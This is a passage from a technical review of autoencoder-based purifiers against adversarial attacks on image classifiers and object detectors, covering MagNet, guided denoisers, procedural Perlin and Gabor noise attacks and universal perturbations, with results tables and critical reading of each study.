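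The strength of the noise can't explain the improvement. Kascenas and colleagues also varied the resolution of the grid while keeping the standard deviation of the original values at 0.2. Interpolation averages those values, which makes the coarse noise about a third weaker than pixel noise drawn with the same setting, but it still worked much better. Changing the standard deviation had less effect than changing the resolution.

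Noise could also be too coarse. Training with a 1 × 1 grid, which changes the brightness of the whole image by a single amount, gave much worse results than training with a 16 × 16 grid. The network can presumably correct a uniform change without learning anything about local anatomy.

The scale of the noise did not need to match the size of the lesions. Kascenas and colleagues tested this by adding artificial lesions to CT scans. These were spheres 5 to 50 millimetres across, placed at random in the brain and twice as bright as normal tissue. The 16 × 16 × 16 grid, whose points were 10 to 14 millimetres apart, worked best over the whole range of sizes. Finer noise did not tend to work better for small spheres, nor coarser noise for large ones. The same settings were best for MRI and CT, although both sets of scans showed heads at similar resolutions.

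### Why finding lesions is only a proxy

These scores measure how well the network exposes lesions, which is easier than restoring the image underneath. If the network replaces a tumour with the wrong tissue, the difference from the input can still be large and the score high. A purifier has to restore the right content, because the classifier takes the purifier's output as its input.

The score also depends only on how the pixels rank, so a lesion that the network merely dims still stands out if the network reproduces the rest of the scan accurately. Kascenas and colleagues also applied a median filter to the difference image, which removes small isolated errors. By contrast, even a faint remainder of an adversarial perturbation can change the classifier's answer.

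Many of the lesions were also easy to see. On MRI, an untrained method that mainly ranks pixels by their brightness in one type of image scored 0.798. The autoencoder trained with coarse noise was only slightly better, and the one trained with Gaussian noise was far worse. Kascenas and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on the difference between input and output may work poorly on lesions that barely change the brightness. Adversarial perturbations also usually change brightness very little.

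The most important difference is that nobody chose the lesions to get past the network, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for patterns that a network trained on coarse noise doesn't remove. The study is therefore good evidence that training noise changes which smooth patterns a network removes, but weak evidence that such a network would be a good defence.

### Training noise or architecture

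Kascenas and colleagues also tested diffusion models, so readers can compare the effect of the noise with that of the method. They trained these models with the same three kinds of noise and used them to find lesions in three ways: adding noise to the scan and removing it step by step, measuring the model's errors in predicting added noise, and redrawing only the regions where those errors were largest.

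Changing from Gaussian to coarse noise raised the area under the curve by 0.26 to 0.54 for the autoencoder and the three diffusion methods, on both kinds of scan. With the type of noise held fixed, the best and worst methods differed by 0.13 to 0.27. The type of noise therefore usually mattered more than the method. Coarse noise was not always best, since simplex noise scored 0.623 and coarse noise 0.573 when the diffusion model denoised CT scans step by step.

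Architecture still has a large effect. Kascenas and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder that resembled the U-Net but had no skip connections and compressed each scan to a bottleneck of 128 numbers. With no noise added to its input, it scored 0.555 on MRI and 0.382 on CT, well above the U-Net trained with Gaussian noise. Such a small bottleneck cannot encode every detail of a lesion, so the autoencoder removes part of the lesion whatever the training noise. It also loses healthy detail, which is probably why the U-Net trained with coarse noise scored even higher.

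Training noise therefore matters most in networks with skip connections. A very narrow bottleneck settles part of what the network removes in advance.

The receptive field also limits how well a network can remove coarse noise. In the U-Net used for MRI, each innermost feature depends on a patch more than 30 pixels wide, several times the spacing of the coarse noise. MagNet's purifier for colour photographs has a receptive field of only 7 × 7 pixels, smaller than that spacing, so training it on coarse noise would probably not help much.

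## Defence tests in which the attacker does not know about the autoencoder

In the simplest defence tests, the attacker chooses perturbations to fool the classifier without knowing that an autoencoder will purify the images first. The main result is the classifier's accuracy on attacked images after purification. Accuracy on clean images also matters, because in use the autoencoder processes every image, attacked or not.

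### Attacks on handwritten digits

In 2014 Gu and Rigazio attacked four small digit classifiers, one of them convolutional. For each image x, the attack searched for a small perturbation r that would push the classifier towards a wrong label l, by lowering

c‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, l)

where L is the classifier's loss for that label and the constant c sets the penalty on large perturbations. These attacks raised the error from 2% or less to more than 99%.

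Gu and Rigazio then trained an autoencoder for each classifier, with adversarial images as inputs and the originals as targets. They also included clean images in the training data, which the autoencoder should leave unchanged. With an autoencoder in front of the classifier, the error on adversarial test images fell to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the autoencoder had trained on attacks against a different classifier. The error on clean images was at most 2.1%.

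Autoencoders trained only on Gaussian noise did almost as well, with errors of 4.9% to 11.5% when the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. This training provides almost no information about adversarial directions, but the network learns to remove perturbations along most directions. An attacker who doesn't know about the autoencoder has no reason to avoid those directions.

Part of the recovery also needs no learning, so an autoencoder's contribution is only the improvement beyond what a simple filter achieves. A fixed blur cut one classifier's error on adversarial images from 99.9% to 43.5% and raised its error on clean images from 1.8% to 2.6%. The attack favoured small perturbations, so many of them probably only just crossed the decision boundary, and a little smoothing was enough to undo them.

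Gu and Rigazio also attacked each autoencoder and its classifier as a single network. These attacks succeeded with perturbations on average 41% to 60% smaller, by the paper's measure of distortion, than those needed against the classifier alone. So the autoencoders that had corrected at least 90% of the errors also made the whole system easier to fool. An attack that doesn't account for the autoencoder can't reveal this, because it doesn't search for perturbations to which the autoencoder is sensitive.

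Gu and Rigazio suggested this was because the autoencoder had been trained without any information about the classification task. They then trained classifiers with a penalty on sensitivity to input changes, which made the smallest successful perturbations 8% to 27% larger than for the original classifiers.

### How MagNet processes an image

MagNet can refuse to classify an image as well as clean it. Meng and Chen begin by passing the image x through an autoencoder P and measuring the reconstruction error

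E(x) = ‖x − P(x)‖

An autoencoder trained on normal images should reproduce a normal image well and an unusual one badly. MagNet rejects an image if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, which is set using only clean images. For digits, it uses two such detectors, one measuring the error with the L2 norm and the other with the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Each may reject at most 0.1% of clean validation images.

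A small reconstruction error can still hide a successful attack, so for CIFAR-10 Meng and Chen added detectors that compare the classifier's output before and after the autoencoder. Let p be the class probabilities for x, q those for P(x), and m the average of p and q. The detector computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL(p‖m) is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) over the classes. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

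Classifiers often give nearly all the probability to one class, which can hide a large change in the underlying scores, called logits. Suppose the logits for two classes change from 10 and 0 to 5 and 0. The first class's probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Dividing the logits by 10 before computing the probabilities makes it fall from 0.73 to 0.62, which is much easier to detect. Meng and Chen used two detectors that divide the logits this way, with divisors (called temperatures) of 10 and 40.

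If no detector rejects the image, the classifier receives the output of the autoencoder, which Meng and Chen call the reformer in this role. In their digit examples, the difference between the reformed image and the clean one had the shape of the digit, so the reformer had largely replaced the adversarial pattern with its own reconstruction error.

The CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three kernels per hidden layer and no pooling, so each hidden layer outputs 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, as many as the image contains, and the design does not force it to discard information. Its training did encourage denoising, because Meng and Chen added Gaussian noise to the training images with a standard deviation of 0.025, or about six grey levels out of 255.

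### Rejected images and the MagNet scores

MagNet reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% for digits and from 90.6% to 86.8% for CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen tested it with ten attacks on each dataset. The iterative attacks repeat the fast gradient sign method in smaller steps, and DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary by treating the classifier as linear at each step. The Carlini-Wagner attack has versions for different norms, including L0, which is the number of pixels changed. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

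| Attack | Perturbation size | No defence | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | L-infinity, 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | L-infinity, 0.05 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterative | L-infinity, 0.01 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative | L-infinity, 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative | L2, 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative | L2, 0.5 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | L-infinity, minimised | 4.5% | 93.4% |
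| Carlini-Wagner | L2, minimised | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L-infinity, minimised | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0, minimised | 0.0% | 77.5% |

Many of these scores are higher than the 86.8% for clean images because Meng and Chen count an adversarial image as a success if MagNet either classifies it correctly or rejects it. A system that rejected every image would score 100% on this measure but zero on clean images.

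Doubling the L2 size of the iterative attack raised MagNet's score from 76.3% to 83.3%, even though it reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy from 18.4% to 6.6%. Larger perturbations should be harder to remove, so the increase probably comes from the detectors rejecting more images. Rejection is useful for a service that can ask for another picture, but these scores don't measure how well the autoencoder cleans images.

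Meng and Chen separated the two effects with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which in its L2 version looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · max(Z_true − Z_other, −κ)

Here Z_true is the logit of the correct class and Z_other is the highest other logit. The attack meets its goal once a wrong class's logit exceeds Z_true by κ, called the confidence. On CIFAR-10 the reformer corrected most images at low confidence but became less effective as κ rose, while the detectors became more effective. At intermediate values of κ, the combined score dipped but stayed above 80%. The autoencoder thus works as a purifier mainly against perturbations that only just change the classifier's decision.

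On digits, MagNet scored at least 99.2% against nine attacks and 92.0% against the L0 attack. Several of these attacks were very weak. Six of the ten left the unprotected classifier at least 72% accurate. The fast gradient sign method left it 96.8% accurate with ε = 0.005, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had used ε = 0.25 on digits. Meng and Chen say they can't rule out that MagNet did well because the attacks were too weak, and they report that it failed when the attacker had its weights.

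### An attack that changes few pixels

A stronger attack, described by Lu, Chen and colleagues in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, soon succeeded against MagNet without using any knowledge of it. The attack adds an L1 penalty, with weight β, to the Carlini-Wagner objective. After each gradient step, it restores any pixel whose total change is no more than β to its original value and reduces every larger change by β. The remaining changes are concentrated in the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

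On digits, this attack succeeded against MagNet on 90% of images, compared with 10% for the Carlini-Wagner attack at its best confidence level. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 80% and 52%. An attack succeeded if the detectors accepted the image and the classifier still got it wrong.

These results come from MagNet networks that Lu and colleagues trained because they could not reproduce the published performance. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was less accurate than the original, at 86.9% instead of 90.6%. Even the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack did far better on CIFAR-10 than Meng and Chen had reported, so the exact success rates may not apply to the original MagNet. The gap between the two attacks is more reliable, since Lu and colleagues ran both on the same networks.

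It is less clear that sparsity caused the gap, because the new perturbations were also larger, with reported L2 sizes about twice as large on digits and six times as large on CIFAR-10. Some of the reported L1 sizes are smaller than the L2 sizes, which is mathematically impossible, so the measurements need caution. But size can't fully explain the gap on digits, because raising the confidence also makes Carlini-Wagner perturbations larger, and that attack's success rate did not exceed 10% at any confidence level.

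Lu and colleagues then tried to repair MagNet. Adding the two divergence detectors to the version for digits cut the new attack's success rate to 56%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.1% to 97.8%. Widening the autoencoders from three kernels per layer to 256 helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack but not against the new one, which succeeded on 94% of images in both datasets. The wide bottleneck for digits holds 64 times as many numbers as the image. It can reproduce a few altered pixels more accurately, which probably lowers the reconstruction error and lets the perturbation through to the classifier.

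### A bottleneck and a U-Net on photographs

Digits and 32 × 32 pictures contain little fine detail for a purifier to lose. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues tested autoencoders on ImageNet photographs, where losing detail matters much more. They protected Inception v3, a standard convolutional classifier, without changing its weights.

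Each of 30,000 training photographs was attacked in seven ways, giving 210,000 adversarial images. The attacks were one-step and iterative gradient sign attacks on Inception v3 and two other classifiers, separately or together, with ε between 1 and 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The purifiers were trained to recover the original photographs from these images, with the sum of absolute pixel differences as the loss.

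One purifier was a convolutional denoising autoencoder that halved the resolution four times and then restored it. The other was a U-Net that used the same basic layers but added skip connections at each resolution. The U-Net also predicted the perturbation and subtracted it from the input, whereas the autoencoder had to produce the whole image. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of either change, though both let fine detail bypass the bottleneck.

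Liao and colleagues tested the purifiers on 10,000 other photographs. Each attacked score in the table is the average of the scores under a one-step attack and an iterative attack. In the Inception v3 rows, the one-step attack targets Inception v3 alone, and the iterative attack targets it together with the two other classifiers used in training. In the Inception v4 rows, both attacks target Inception v4, a related classifier that was not used in training.

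| Test | No purifier | Autoencoder | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.7% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
| Attack on Inception v3, ε = 4 | 14.5% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Attack on Inception v3, ε = 16 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 13.8% |
| Attack on Inception v4, ε = 4 | 61.2% | 55.9% | 67.5% |
| Attack on Inception v4, ε = 16 | 41.0% | 48.8% | 55.7% |
| Pixel error, clean images | 0 | 0.0360 | 0.0150 |
| Pixel error, attack on Inception v3, ε = 16 | 0.0437 | 0.0360 | 0.0164 |

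Against the larger attack on Inception v3, the U-Net's output was more than twice as close to the clean image as the autoencoder's. But Inception v3 correctly classified only 13.8% of the U-Net's images, slightly fewer than with no purifier, compared with 36.7% of the autoencoder's.

The autoencoder's pixel error was the same for clean and attacked images, so most of the error must come from lost detail. Its bottleneck removed much of the perturbation, but it also removed fine texture, which the classifier needed. The U-Net's skip connections preserved the texture, along with enough of the perturbation to harm classification.

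The autoencoder's advantage disappeared when the attacks were generated using Inception v4. Those perturbations were less tailored to Inception v3, so the autoencoder needed to remove less of each one, and the loss of image detail became the bigger problem. At ε = 4, the classifier was less accurate with the autoencoder than with no purifier.

Other tasks involve the same trade-off. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network labels every pixel of pictures with small, crowded shapes. Adding skip connections raised its average overlap with the true regions from 0.870 to 0.943, because upsampling cannot restore boundaries that pooling has removed. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats skip connections as a weakness in denoising, since they also carry the unwanted signal to the decoder. Loss of detail also harms detectors that place boxes around objects.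 *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests with procedural noise, a shallow convolutional autoencoder improved rough localisation but made precise localisation slightly worse.

### Error amplification

The U-Net reduced the pixel error of the larger attack by 62%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164. The remaining error is close to that of an unpurified attack with ε = 4, which has a pixel error of 0.0177 and reduces the classifier's accuracy to 14.5%. The remaining perturbation is therefore large enough to cause misclassification if it still points in a harmful direction.

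Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation the U-Net predicted at each pixel against the actual one and fitted a line. The slope was below 1, so the U-Net tended to remove only part of the perturbation. If it removed the same fraction everywhere, the remaining perturbation would be a fainter copy with the same signs, still aligned with the classifier's gradient.

They then followed the remaining error through the classifier. For each layer l, with output f_l, they calculated the relative change

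E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where x is the clean image and x̂ the purified one. The U-Net's error started far below that of the unpurified attack but grew from layer to layer. At the top it was close to the attack's and much larger than that of random noise. Liao and colleagues call this error amplification. The curves average only 30 images, but they agree with the accuracy figures for thousands.

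The comparison with random noise shows that the classifier is more sensitive to some small changes than to others. Pixel loss trains the purifier to make the remaining error small, but even a small error can change the classifier's score a lot if it points in a harmful direction.

Simple filters show a similar gap between image quality and protection. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested blurring, JPEG compression and four other methods, none of them an autoencoder. PSNR had no statistically significant correlation with how often two classifiers recovered the right answer. The test used only a few settings per classifier and could have missed a moderate correlation, but it gives no support for choosing a purifier by PSNR.

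### A loss on the classifier's output

Liao and colleagues' remedy was to train the U-Net to preserve the classifier's output instead of the pixels. The new loss is

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

where f gives the classifier's logits. Training changes only the purifier. The gradient passes back through the fixed classifier and tells the U-Net which remaining errors matter. In other versions, the loss compared the features in the classifier's last convolutional layer or used the true labels.

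| Defence | Clean images | Attack on Inception v3, ε = 16 | Attack on Inception v4, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, feature loss | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| U-Net, label loss | 74.9% | 73.2% | 71.1% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

Training the same U-Net design with the logit loss raised accuracy under the larger attack from 13.8% to 69.2%, so skip connections do not prevent a purifier from working against an attacker who does not know about it. They let a perturbation through when the training loss barely penalises it.

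The new U-Net's output was farther from the original image, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial image had been. The network partly cancelled the perturbation and also added changes that helped the classifier. It is no longer a denoiser in the usual sense, and Liao and colleagues describe it as an "anti-adversarial transformer".

These added changes also helped ResNet, which has a different design from Inception v3. The U-Net trained with Inception v3 raised ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7% on the images attacked with ε = 16, although neither attack targeted ResNet alone. Liao and colleagues also trained the purifier on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, where it raised accuracy from 15.3% to 65.7%.

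Both attacks in the Inception v3 tests were among the seven used in training, although the photographs were different. The Inception v4 results are better evidence of generalisation, though the attack methods were again the same. The comparison with adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images, is limited because the attacker computed the perturbations on undefended classifiers. Neither the purifier nor the adversarially trained classifier faced an attack on the complete defence.

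A 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference tested the defence more independently. The organisers ran each team's defence on 5,000 images that the teams had not seen, using 156 attacks submitted by participants. Liao and colleagues entered four classifiers, each with its own purifier trained with the feature loss, and averaged the classifiers' logits. They came first among 107 teams with a normalised score of 0.953, against 0.924 for the second team, and their system ran faster than the other leading entries. The attacks were more varied than those in the team's own experiments, but they were designed for use against many defences and not tailored to this one.

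Liao and colleagues call the attacks on Inception v3 "white-box" because the attacker knows all of the classifier's weights. They add in a footnote that these are oblivious attacks under Carlini and Wagner's definition. The 69.2% is therefore accuracy against an attacker who does not know about the U-Net. Later researchers attacked the U-Net and classifier together and got a very different result.

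### Later tests with unaware attackers

Researchers have continued to test new purifiers this way, often on small images. Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, trained a denoising autoencoder that compressed each digit to 16 numbers, first on random noise and then on adversarial images. Against the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 23% to 84%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 98% to 95%. A narrow bottleneck can remove the perturbation and still restore the wrong digit, as when the autoencoder turned an attacked 4 into an image that was classified as a 9.

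Goel also tried setting every pixel above a threshold to white and the rest to black. This reached 91% at ε = 0.1, seven points more than the autoencoder, but fell to 5% at ε = 0.3. Digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels, so a method can score well at low noise while using very little information about images.

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, Mandal (2023) trained a U-shaped convolutional autoencoder to map adversarial images to clean ones, with Gaussian noise added in the bottleneck. Mandal used images of digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Projected gradient descent is an iterative gradient sign attack that starts at a random point within the limit on perturbation size.

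| Images and attack | No purifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fast gradient sign, ε = 0.60 | 26.5% | 92.1% |
| Digits, projected gradient descent, ε = 0.15 | 4.2% | 94.1% |
| Clothes, fast gradient sign, ε = 0.60 | 14.2% | 73.9% |
| Clothes, projected gradient descent, ε = 0.15 | 29.4% | 72.9% |

The autoencoder took 8 milliseconds per image, while Defense-GAN, which searches for a matching output from an image generator, took almost 15 seconds. Defense-GAN scored 85.3% on the digits with ε = 0.60. Mandal notes the disadvantage that the autoencoder assumes a particular type of attack, while Defense-GAN does not. Mandal gives no accuracy for clean images passed through the autoencoder, so its effect on accuracy in ordinary use is unknown.

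The large ε makes the result look stronger than it is. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.60 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no purifier could then do better than guessing. An accuracy of 92.1% at this ε means that the one-step attack produced perturbations far weaker than the worst ones allowed.

Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, replaced the convolutional autoencoder with a transformer that receives both the image and its wavelet components, which separate coarse structure from fine detail. They found that attacks affected the fine components most. Deleting these components would reduce accuracy on clean images, so the transformer combines them with the coarse ones to rebuild the image. After training the transformer, they retrained the classifier on its output.

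On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05, the complete system was 83% to 84% accurate under four gradient sign attacks, compared with 92.1% for the unprotected classifier on clean images. With the purifier but no retraining of the classifier, accuracy was 69% to 75%. Retraining therefore added between 8 and 15 percentage points, so a comparison of purifiers should use the lower figures. Pramanick and colleagues report no attack computed through the purifier, so their results do not address the problem that Gu and Rigazio found in 2014.

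In tests by Mukta and colleagues, the attacker knows the classifier but not the filter, and they call the filter's success rates upper bounds. Under the smallest one-step attack, the best filter restored the right answer for 52% of images with ResNet50 but only 26% with MobileNetV2, a compact classifier for phones and cameras. They also report almost no recovery for a third classifier, EfficientNetB0, but that result is harder to interpret because an input-scaling problem affected its image-quality measurements. An attacker who took the filter into account could do at least as much damage, so the low figure for MobileNetV2 is more informative than a high one would be.

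## Tests with procedural noise and other structured patterns

Attackers can fool a classifier without its gradients by adding procedural noise, a type of pattern that a short formula generates from a few parameters. Graphics programmers use it to draw textures such as clouds and marble. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) found that faint patterns of this kind cause far more errors than random noise of the same size. Nearby pixels in these patterns have related values, and denoisers trained on random noise should handle this kind of structure worst.

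### Making Perlin and Gabor noise

Perlin noise begins with a square lattice laid over the image. Each lattice point has a random arrow of length one, which defines a tilted plane that is zero at the point and rises in the arrow's direction. Inside each square, the noise is a blend of the planes from the four corners. At a fraction t of the way across, the blending weight is

s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³

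This rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, so neighbouring squares join smoothly. Writing p for the basic noise, Co and colleagues add up to four copies, called octaves, each on a lattice twice as fine as the last:

S(x, y) = Σₙ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x / λ₁, 2ⁿ⁻¹y / λ₂)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the horizontal and vertical lattice spacings in pixels. The sum looks like soft blotches. A sine colour map then turns the blotches into bands:

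G(x, y) = sin(2πφ S(x, y))

If S rises from 0 to 0.5 across a blotch and φ is 20, the sine completes ten cycles, so the gentle slope becomes ten light and ten dark bands that follow the blotch's contours. The pattern's four parameters are the two spacings, the number of octaves and φ.

Gabor noise consists of many copies of one Gabor filter, centred on random points. The formula for the filter is

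g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) × cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)]

The parameter σ controls how quickly the wave fades, λ sets its wavelength and ω sets its orientation. The overlapping copies form an even texture of stripes. A fourth parameter lets the texture combine up to 12 orientations, which makes it less directional. Co and colleagues also equalise the contrast so that the stripes range from full light to full dark everywhere.

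### Error rates on photographs

Co and colleagues generated 1,000 patterns of each type with random parameters and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel by more than 16 levels out of 255. For comparison, they used 10,000 random patterns in which every value was either +16 or −16. The table gives error rates for Inception v3, which misclassifies 22.3% of the unaltered photographs.

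| Pattern, ranked by errors caused | Random | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| 25th percentile | 26.8% | 39.9% | 47.2% |
| Median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| 75th percentile | 27.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Strongest | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

The median random pattern added 4.7 percentage points to the error rate, and the median Perlin pattern added 35.4. The random patterns changed every value by the full 16 levels, which gives the largest L2 norm the limit allows, so size can't explain the difference. Correlation between nearby pixels isn't enough by itself to make a pattern more harmful, since the weakest Gabor pattern did less harm than any of the random ones.

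These figures are for a single pattern added to every photograph. An attacker who can try all 1,000 Perlin patterns on each photograph causes errors on 93.6% of the photographs, compared with 46.8% when trying 10,000 random patterns. If the attacker also sees the class probabilities, an optimisation method can choose which parameters to try next. With a limit of 100 tries, this method succeeded on 91.6% of the photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly, and successful attacks took seven tries on average.

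Adversarial training gave limited protection. Co and colleagues compared two versions of another classifier, Inception ResNet v2, one of which had also been trained on gradient-based attacks. Both misclassified 20.1% of unaltered photographs. Trying all the Perlin patterns raised the error rate to 87.0% for the standard version and 79.4% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained version was most sensitive to wide bands, with a correlation of 0.90 between the wavelength of the Gabor noise and the error rate. Co and colleagues suspect that the gradient attacks used in training produced mostly fine patterns.

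### Why these patterns work

Co and colleagues propose that procedural noise exploits low-level features. The first layers of image classifiers learn filters that look like Gabor filters, so stripes could strongly activate many of them across the whole image and disrupt what the later layers compute from their responses.

Several observations fit this explanation. A pattern that fools one classifier tends to fool others, which have learned similar early filters. One Perlin pattern produced error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 73.2% on Inception v3 and 45.9% on the adversarially trained network. Most patterns also don't push images towards one particular class, as they might if the classifier recognised the texture itself. There are exceptions, such as a Gabor pattern that caused 37.8% of the images it affected to be classified as "window screen". However, the resemblance between the noise and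 the filters has only been judged by eye, and Co and colleagues did not measure how the patterns change the activity of early layers.

A follow-up paper, *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019), shows that a network's sensitivity to random noise is a poor guide to its sensitivity to structured noise. With changes of up to 12 levels, the median random pattern changed more of ResNet-50's predictions (25.8%) than VGG-19's (21.0%), but the median Gabor pattern changed more of VGG-19's (55.5%) than ResNet-50's (46.8%).

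### A median filter as a purifier

Co and colleagues tested a simple purifier, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. They retrained Inception v3 with the filter in front so the classifier could adapt to the loss of detail. For perturbation sizes from 4 to 16, the filter lowered the mean and median error rates by 13.2 to 16.9 percentage points for Perlin noise and by 7.2 to 10.8 for Gabor noise. Even with the largest of these reductions, the median Perlin pattern at size 16 would still cause errors on more than 40% of photographs.

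A 3 × 3 median filter leaves straight bands unchanged if they are at least two pixels wide and lie on a flat background, because wherever the filter is centred, at least six of the nine values come from the same band as the central pixel. Co and colleagues similarly suggest that the full-strength swings from light to dark helped the patterns persist.

### An autoencoder in front of an object detector

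Object detectors have the same weakness. A detector draws labelled boxes, and a box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all classes. Co and colleagues tested the detector YOLO v3 with changes of up to 16 levels. Random noise left its mAP at about 0.34, whereas three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved it. For people, recall fell sharply while precision rose slightly, so the patterns mostly made the detector miss people rather than report false ones.

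In December 2025, Song and colleagues at Korea University tested whether a convolutional autoencoder could undo this damage. Their encoder has one 3 × 3 convolution with 32 kernels, followed by 2 × 2 max-pooling. The decoder has another 3 × 3 convolution with 32 kernels, upsampling, and a final layer that produces the three colour channels. They trained it to reproduce 18,135 clean pictures of vehicles and scenes containing them, then tested it on 999 others with Perlin noise added. The detector was YOLOv5. The first score in the table is an average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

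| Images given to the detector | mAP | mAP at overlap 0.5 | mAP at overlap 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With Perlin noise, after the autoencoder | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The noise lowered the detector's mAP by 0.125, and the autoencoder recovered 0.006, or 4.8% of the loss. Song and colleagues report a 3.7% recovery because they divide by the score under attack. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the autoencoder recovered 14% of the loss. At 0.75, where boxes must fit more precisely, it made the result worse, which Song and colleagues attribute to lost detail.

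The design does little to make the network remove noise. A 400 × 400 colour image contains 480,000 numbers, and the bottleneck contains 200 × 200 × 32 = 1,280,000, almost three times as many, so the network does not have to compress the image. The training inputs were all clean, so the loss did not discourage copying them.

The receptive field is also small. Song and colleagues do not state the kernel size of the last layer, but if it is 3 × 3, each output pixel depends on a patch about 10 pixels wide. That is too small for the network to tell a broad band from part of a road or a car door.

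But the pattern probably had fine grain as well as broad bands. Song and colleagues set the lattice spacing to 30 pixels, φ to 30 and the number of octaves to two. If they used the formula of Co and colleagues, the first octave has a slope of 1/30 per pixel at each lattice point, which takes the sine through a full cycle in one pixel. A network trained to remove random noise might have removed some of the resulting grain.

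Three comparisons would help to separate the causes. Passing clean images through the autoencoder would show how much accuracy the detector loses from blurring alone, since the network may have removed a fair amount of noise but lost the benefit by blurring the objects. Adding random noise of the same size would show whether the pattern's structure matters, since a network trained to copy might fail on random noise too. Training the same network on noisy images would test whether the failure comes from the training or the architecture. This last comparison is especially relevant because coarse training noise led to a large improvement in brain scans.

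Without them, we can't tell from the study why this autoencoder failed against this pattern. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one noise setting and a very simple network. The attack was also weak, because they fixed the pattern in advance and did not adjust it to the detector or the autoencoder.

### Universal perturbations and a network trained to remove them

Co and colleagues' patterns are examples of universal perturbations, which fool a classifier on most images without being tailored to each one. For a classifier C and a perturbation ρ, the definition requires

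Pr[C(x + ρ) ≠ C(x)] ≥ δ, with ‖ρ‖ ≤ ξ

where the probability is over natural images x. Attackers usually compute such a perturbation from the classifier. The original algorithm goes through a set of images, finds the smallest extra change that fools the classifier on each, adds it to ρ and then scales or clips ρ back to the size limit.

Universal perturbations should be comparatively easy for a purifier to remove, because the same pattern appears on every image. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) trained a convolutional "perturbation rectifying network" to remove them. The network has no pooling, and its main layers each hold 64 feature maps at full resolution, which is 21 times as many numbers as the image. They trained it with the classifier's own loss, so that the fixed classifier would give a perturbed image the same label as the clean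 original.

Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 universal perturbations of each type for each classifier. They trained on 20 of these and 230 synthetic ones made by combining them, and kept five for testing. For GoogLeNet, with changes of up to 10 levels, the rectifying network restored accuracy to 95.6% of its value on clean images. But half the test images were clean, which raises the score. If the network leaves accuracy on clean images unchanged, a restoration score of R means that accuracy on the perturbed half is 2R − 1 times the clean accuracy, or about 91% of it here.

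The good results did not extend to other perturbations. In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019) tested the rectifying network on a different classifier, CaffeNet. The table gives restoration scores, including those for their own defence, which repairs the classifier's most vulnerable feature maps instead of the image.

| Perturbation | No defence | Rectifying network | Feature repair |
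|---|---|---|---|
| Type used in training, size 10 | 0.596 | 0.936 | 0.976 |
| Same type, size 15 | 0.543 | 0.603 | 0.952 |
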